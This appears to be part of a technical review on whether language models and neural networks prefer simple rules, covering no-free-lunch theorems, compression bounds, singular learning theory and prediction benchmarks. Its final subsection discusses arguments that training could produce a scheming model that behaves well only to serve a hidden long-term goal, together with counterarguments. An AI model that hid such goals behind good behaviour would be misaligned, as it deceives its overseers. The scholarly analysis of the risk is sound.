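The most direct check is to score the same sequences in several languages and report how well the rankings agree. A high rank correlation is reassuring, but pairs of sequences on which the languages disagree are more informative. For example, a row of 4s and a row of 3s are equally simple when described as repeated blocks, but not when described as formulas. If a model gave both rows about the same probability, the language of repeated blocks would describe its preference better.

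A study can also vary the primitives. If the arithmetic language had the number 1 as a leaf, the constant 3 would take one operator (2 + 1) and tie with 4. If it had a remainder operator, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 would take one operator (the remainder of i divided by 2), the same as the squares, so the reversal at the start of this section would become a tie. A fall in probability that persists through several such changes is better evidence of simplicity bias than one that depends on a single operator.

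Replacing the symbols in the data, most simply by flipping every bit, tests the model. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1 and 7, 4, 7, 4 need blocks of the same length, so any difference in probability comes from the symbols and not the pattern. Renaming the language's instructions tests nothing. Ozelim and Zenil show that if the brackets still match, each program has a renamed partner of the same length with the same output, so every output keeps its total weight. Testing whether the result depends on the language requires changing the set of instructions, the way the machine handles input and output, or the kind of machine.

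A compressor is a useful control because one can compare sequences that have the same Lempel–Ziv complexity but formulas of different lengths. If the model's preference disappears, the original result was probably due to repetition. Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of untrained networks followed a Lempel–Ziv measure. Sterkenburg considers this an interesting finding about one type of compression, but sees little use in treating the measure as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. Mingard and colleagues also report similar results with other complexity measures, so their finding doesn't depend on one compressor.

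### Agreement between machine families

In the broadest comparison across machines, Ozelim and Zenil report how well description lengths on machine F agree with the published Coding Theorem Method values for small Turing machines. The comparison covers all binary strings of up to 12 bits, which gives 4,095 cases when each string and its flipped version are counted as one.

| Version of machine F | Correlation | Rank correlation |
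|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79–0.81 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Symmetric | 0.91–0.92 | 0.84–0.86 |

The machines have different designs, and one measure uses the shortest program while the other uses frequency, so the agreement is good evidence that the ranking isn't specific to F. It also supports the correction for zeros, which accounts for a large part of the improvement. But some of the agreement probably comes from length alone, since longer strings tend to have higher complexity on any machine. Correlations among strings of equal length would be a better guide for experiments that compare such strings.

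Agreement between languages about the complexity of strings also doesn't show that the models' scores would stay the same in another language. F-ICL requires the probability of an output given an input and some examples, but the published Turing-machine values cover only machines that start with a blank tape, and so with no input. Ozelim and Zenil therefore could not score the models against a second machine.

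When they allowed longer programs and removed the time penalty, the models' ranking barely changed, and most models stayed on the same side of random typing. On the induction task, the number of configurations farther from the reference than random typing fell from 80 of 81 to 76, and the four that changed sides had all been within 0.02 of the dividing line. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the limit, but both versions use the same machine, so this check doesn't show whether the result depends on the language.

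Ozelim and Zenil put more trust in findings that don't involve the reference, such as models' failure to flip their answers on flipped tasks. For the other findings, they propose repeating the comparison with a different family of machines. This could reuse the models' stored predictions, but the new reference would require another full enumeration of programs.

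## Does a preference for simplicity explain why models generalise?

A simplicity bias helps a learner with new data only if the rules behind those data tend to be simple in the same sense. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that they are, as a small counting example shows.

### No free lunch

There are 16 ways to label the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 with 0 or 1. Suppose a learner sees the labels of the first three inputs and has to guess the fourth. Whatever those three labels are, exactly two labellings fit them, one with a 0 for the last input and one with a 1. After seeing 1, 1, 1, a learner that prefers simple rules would guess 1, and a learner that always makes the opposite guess would guess 0. Every learner, including these two, guesses correctly for eight of the 16 labellings.

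This is a case of the no free lunch theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples, which is 50% when there are two labels. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count for functions from n inputs to k outputs. After m observations, k^(n−m) functions still fit, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible answer at any unseen input.

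Past experience can't supply the missing preference, because the same counting argument applies to whole problems as well as to inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day, the creatures are given a number, and only those that return the same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors return those three numbers correctly. But if every function was equally common in the original population, only one in 19 of them survives a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than guessing.

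Goldblum and colleagues proved a version that covers almost every random dataset instead of an average. Suppose fair coin flips determine n labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

average log-loss ≥ 1 − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n bits,

where K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. A classifier of a million bits facing 100 million random labels can't get its loss below about 0.99 bits per label, and guessing gives 1. The reason is that a classifier, together with corrections to its predictions, describes the labels. If a small classifier did much better than guessing, this description would be shorter than the list of labels, and random labels almost never have such a description. A larger network can still memorise them, but it has to store about one bit for each label.

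Both theorems apply to labels drawn uniformly at random, so they don't rule out learning from real labels, which aren't drawn that way. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular datasets and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most cases the compressed labels were much smaller than a plain list of labels, even counting the network's compressed weights and the decompression code.

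### A bound on the test error

A standard bound connects compressibility with generalisation. If a model trains on n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here K is the trained model's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, for a language whose programs mark their own end. For K = 1,000, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 0.076. A model with a training error of 2% would therefore have a test error of at most 9.6%, with 99% confidence. For K = 10,000 the added term is 0.24. Above about 43,000 bits the added term exceeds 0.5, the error rate of random guessing between two labels.

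The proof starts with a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this model's test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training uses the data to choose a model, so the bound has to hold for all models at once. The proof therefore allows each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−K), and by the Kraft inequality these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives the added term.

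The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with millions of weights can have a useful bound if its trained weights compress to a few thousand bits. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays. They turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. The networks did well, and the bounds from their compressed sizes came close to their test errors. This is good evidence that the trained networks' simplicity accounts for most of their success.

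However, the bound alone doesn't show that training finds compressible solutions, because it holds for whatever model training produces, and K has to be measured afterwards. A network that memorised its labels would have a large K, and the bound would guarantee nothing. A small K isn't enough for good performance either. A model that always answers 0 has almost no gap between training and test error, but it may be wrong half the time. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a model with a large K might still generalise well for some other reason.

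The proof also works for any code, provided that someone fixes the code before seeing the data. A code that gives its shortest names to bizarre functions is as valid as one that favours straight lines. Goldblum and colleagues apply the bound without ranking models by simplicity. If a researcher uses 20,000 validation examples to pick the best of 100 million models, giving every model equal weight, the gap between validation and test error is below 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. The bound on test error is low when the list of candidates is short and includes a good one, so simplicity is useful if it produces such a list.

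Language models raise a further difficulty because the tokens of a text aren't independent examples. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it unclear whether explanations of this kind apply to practical networks, and cite research that supports each view.

### Short programs, low sensitivity and large volumes

The bound explains generalisation only if training tends to find simple solutions, and "simple" can mean several things for a network. It can mean that a short program computes the same function, or that the function has low sensitivity, so its output rarely changes when one part of the input changes. Parity is simple by the first definition but not the second, because a short program can compute it, yet flipping any input bit changes its output.

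Singular learning theory offers another measure. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. It measures how much of the space of weights gives nearly the lowest possible loss. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the weights need less precision.

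Models with the same number of weights can differ greatly in this respect. Here are three with two weights, each between −1 and 1, so that the total area is 4:

| Loss above the minimum | Settings with the lowest loss | λ | Area with a loss of at most 0.0001 | Bits needed to locate that area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | One point | 1 | 0.0003 | 13.6 |
| w₁² | A line | ½ | 0.04 | 6.6 |
| (w₁w₂)² | Two crossing lines | ½ (with m = 2) | 0.22 | 4.2 |

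The bottom row shows the loss of a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The correct output is always 0, so the network's output is correct whenever either weight is 0.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned these volumes into a description length. Their code gives short names to the functions that fill a large volume. With n examples, the combined length of the model and the data exceeds the ideal length for the data alone by

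λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

When each weight affects the output in its own way, λ is half the number of weights, and the leading term is the Bayesian penalty of ½ log n per weight. Networks usually have a smaller λ because many of their weights are redundant. The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can represent their true distribution exactly.

Urdshals and colleagues also tested the idea on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. They compressed each model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, until its loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated λ could be compressed less before reaching that limit. When the weights were stored less precisely, this relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of how much information the weights hold. The experiment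 didn't test whether models with a lower λ generalise better. Also, nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

### Can a longer program be simpler?

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) extend the learning coefficient, λ, to ordinary programs. They imagine a universal machine that sometimes misreads the program it is running. Each symbol of the program has its own probability of error, and these probabilities take the place of a network's weights, so every program has a learning coefficient. A symbol that the program never uses adds nothing to λ, because misreading it doesn't change the output. To that extent, measuring simplicity by volume agrees with measuring it by program length.

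Bayesian learning can in principle favour the longer of two programs with identical outputs if the longer one corrects errors. As a simplified example, suppose a short program uses a symbol once and gives a wrong answer if it misreads it. If the probability of a misreading is r, the excess loss is roughly r². A longer program does the calculation three times and takes a majority vote, so it gives a wrong answer only if at least two readings are wrong. The probability of this is about 3r², and the excess loss is about 9r⁴. To keep the excess loss within 0.0001, r can be as high as 0.01 in the short program and 0.058 in the long one. The symbol's contribution to λ falls from ½ to ¼, which saves about 5 bits after a million examples. The voting instructions add bits of their own, so the longer program is favoured only if it protects enough symbols.

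The two measures are still connected. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, built a single program that picks weights for a given model at random and generates data from them, narrowing down its choice of weights as the data get longer. The probability it gives to any data is within a factor of 5.2 of the model's Bayesian average over all weights. Since this program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, the dominance property applies. For independent examples it gives

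−ln M(x) ≤ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a constant,

where M(x) is the Solomonoff probability of the data x, and L is the average loss of the best weights. The constant covers the description of the model. A small learning coefficient therefore guarantees a short code under Solomonoff induction, apart from the loss that no choice of weights can avoid.

The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but a model that treats each digit as an independent draw can't predict them better than chance, whatever its λ.

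All of this theory concerns Bayesian learning, but networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights step by step. There is some evidence that volume still matters. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised well without any gradient-based training. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute fill a disproportionately large volume, so a random search for weights that fit the data is more likely to find one. Narrow networks are related to short programs because small networks can encode small logic circuits, but the two aren't the same.

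### A test on 48 hidden rules

If simplicity helped automatically, weighting rules by program length should beat weighting them equally. Zenil and colleagues compared the two using 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences, from four families that include repeating patterns and rules that combine earlier bits. They picked 48 rules, 12 from each family, that produced sequences with ambiguous openings. Each predictor received the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64.

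| Predictor | Accuracy | Hidden rule recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average over the rules that fit | 0.748 | 16.7% |
| Weighting by a different code length, pyCDM | 0.717 | 37.5% |
| Weighting by program length | 0.654 | 10.4% |
| Small transformer | 0.544 | 0% |
| Context-tree weighting, a statistical method | 0.538 | 2.1% |

Weighting by program length did clearly worse than equal weighting, since their 95% confidence intervals (0.600 to 0.705 and 0.717 to 0.780) don't overlap. It was also overconfident, with an average log-loss of 1.8 on the next bit. A predictor that always assigns 50% to each outcome would have scored no more than 1.

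This result fits the no free lunch theorem. If the researchers had drawn the hidden rules at random with probabilities set by program length, weighting by length would have had the lowest possible expected log-loss. Instead, they chose equal numbers of ambiguous rules from each family, so the weights didn't match the task. The ranking might well change with another selection of rules, and Zenil and colleagues don't present it as a general ordering of simplicity measures.

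Equal weighting also reflects a strong preference for simplicity. It includes only rules with programs of at most 26 bits, which produce a tiny fraction of the 2^128 possible sequences of 128 bits. An equal average over every possible continuation would be right half the time. The test therefore supports considering only short rules, and is evidence only against giving the shorter ones among them more weight.

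We can learn little about language models from the transformer's score. The transformer was a two-layer network trained only on the same 16 bits, and Zenil and colleagues describe it as a baseline, not a stand-in for a large model. Unlike the transformer, the predictors that beat it by a wide margin had a list of candidate rules to choose from, which was probably their main advantage.

More data made the choice of weighting much less important. In a second experiment, learners that searched for rules started with eight bits and received one more true bit in each of 14 rounds. Their final accuracy was 0.99 when the extra bits came from random positions and 1.00 when they came from the positions where the learner's predictions were least certain.

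### Short programs that are too hard to run or find

Goldblum and colleagues proved that a small model can't learn incompressible labels, but this doesn't imply that every compressible dataset is learnable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret key into a long string. Cryptographers believe that some of these are secure, meaning that no algorithm with a realistic running time can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. If a secure generator takes 5,000 bits to write down and its key has 256, a million bits of its output have a complexity of little more than 5,256 bits, yet no practical learner could distinguish them from coin flips.

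Transformers have a tighter limit, because they do a bounded amount of computation for each token. As Goldblum and colleagues point out, this stops them from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well, so they may instead learn shortcuts that fail on new data. Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do more computation, as it did for parity, but its context length still limits how much.

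A learner with limited computation may even do better with a longer description. In Conway's Game of Life, a few short rules determine how cells on a grid live and die. With unlimited time, a learner could use these rules alone to predict the grid exactly. A learner without enough computation to simulate every step can instead learn that certain shapes, such as gliders, travel across the grid in a regular way. Finzi and colleagues argue that such a learner can extract more structure from the data than the rules contain. The game-playing system AlphaZero is a similar case. It trained without human games, and the rules of its games and its training procedure are easy to write down, but the trained network is large.

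Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of information in the model that gives the data their shortest total description within a limit on computation. It separates structure that a learner can use from what looks random to that learner. They intend it as a guide to choosing training data, and stress that a high value doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

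### Simplicity relative to what a learner already knows

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that models generalise because real data and neural networks share a preference for low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they ask what the complexity is measured relative to and why the preference should continue to work. Its past success can't justify expecting it to continue working, because the no free lunch counting argument applies to past problems as well.

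Their answer uses their measure of simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. They give Solomonoff induction access to a store of that information, q, and prove a limit on how far it can fall behind any rival. If the rival has program p and the data are x, then

loss of Solomonoff induction with q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant,

where I(p : x) is the information about x that p contains and q lacks. A program with next year's sports results written into it could win by a wide margin, but nobody can write that program today. A program that contains a million random digits is also very long, so the usual limit based on program length would allow it a huge lead. Random digits carry no information about the data, however, so the new limit stays small.

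The theorem guarantees only that no predictor one could realistically have built would do much better than the uncomputable ideal, whose predictions may still be inaccurate. That is a reasonable reply to the no free lunch theorem, but it explains the success of actual models only if they come close to the ideal, and the evidence for that is still preliminary.

If the store includes a language model's training data, the model could easily infer a rule from a prompt because it already holds most of the rule's parts, even if the rule would be long in a language such as machine F's. This fits Deora and colleagues' experiments, where transformers preferred the simpler kind of Markov chain only if their training data had included it. But training data can't be the whole explanation. Ebtekar and colleagues note that even a network trained on the output of random programs could behave in any way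 on inputs it hasn't seen. If it does well on them, the architecture or the training method must also have a suitable bias.

### Arguments about learned goals

Some arguments about AI risk also depend on a measure of simplicity. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether training could produce a model that behaves well only because this serves a hidden long-term goal. One argument for this possibility is that many goals would lead to such behaviour, so the simplest of them is probably simpler than the goal the developers intended. Carlsmith doubts that the difference in simplicity is large. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that a network need not contain a separate goal at all. Even if it does, the relevant length is the goal's length when expressed in the network's own concepts. In an efficient code, a concept that makes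 up one in 1,000 references would have a name of about 10 bits, however long its definition is. Experiments on number sequences use a language chosen by the researchers, so they don't measure this length. They also compare different outputs, whereas the goals in Carlsmith's argument lead to the same behaviour during training. A model's preference for 0,1,0,1 over a less regular sequence is therefore very weak evidence about which goal training would produce.
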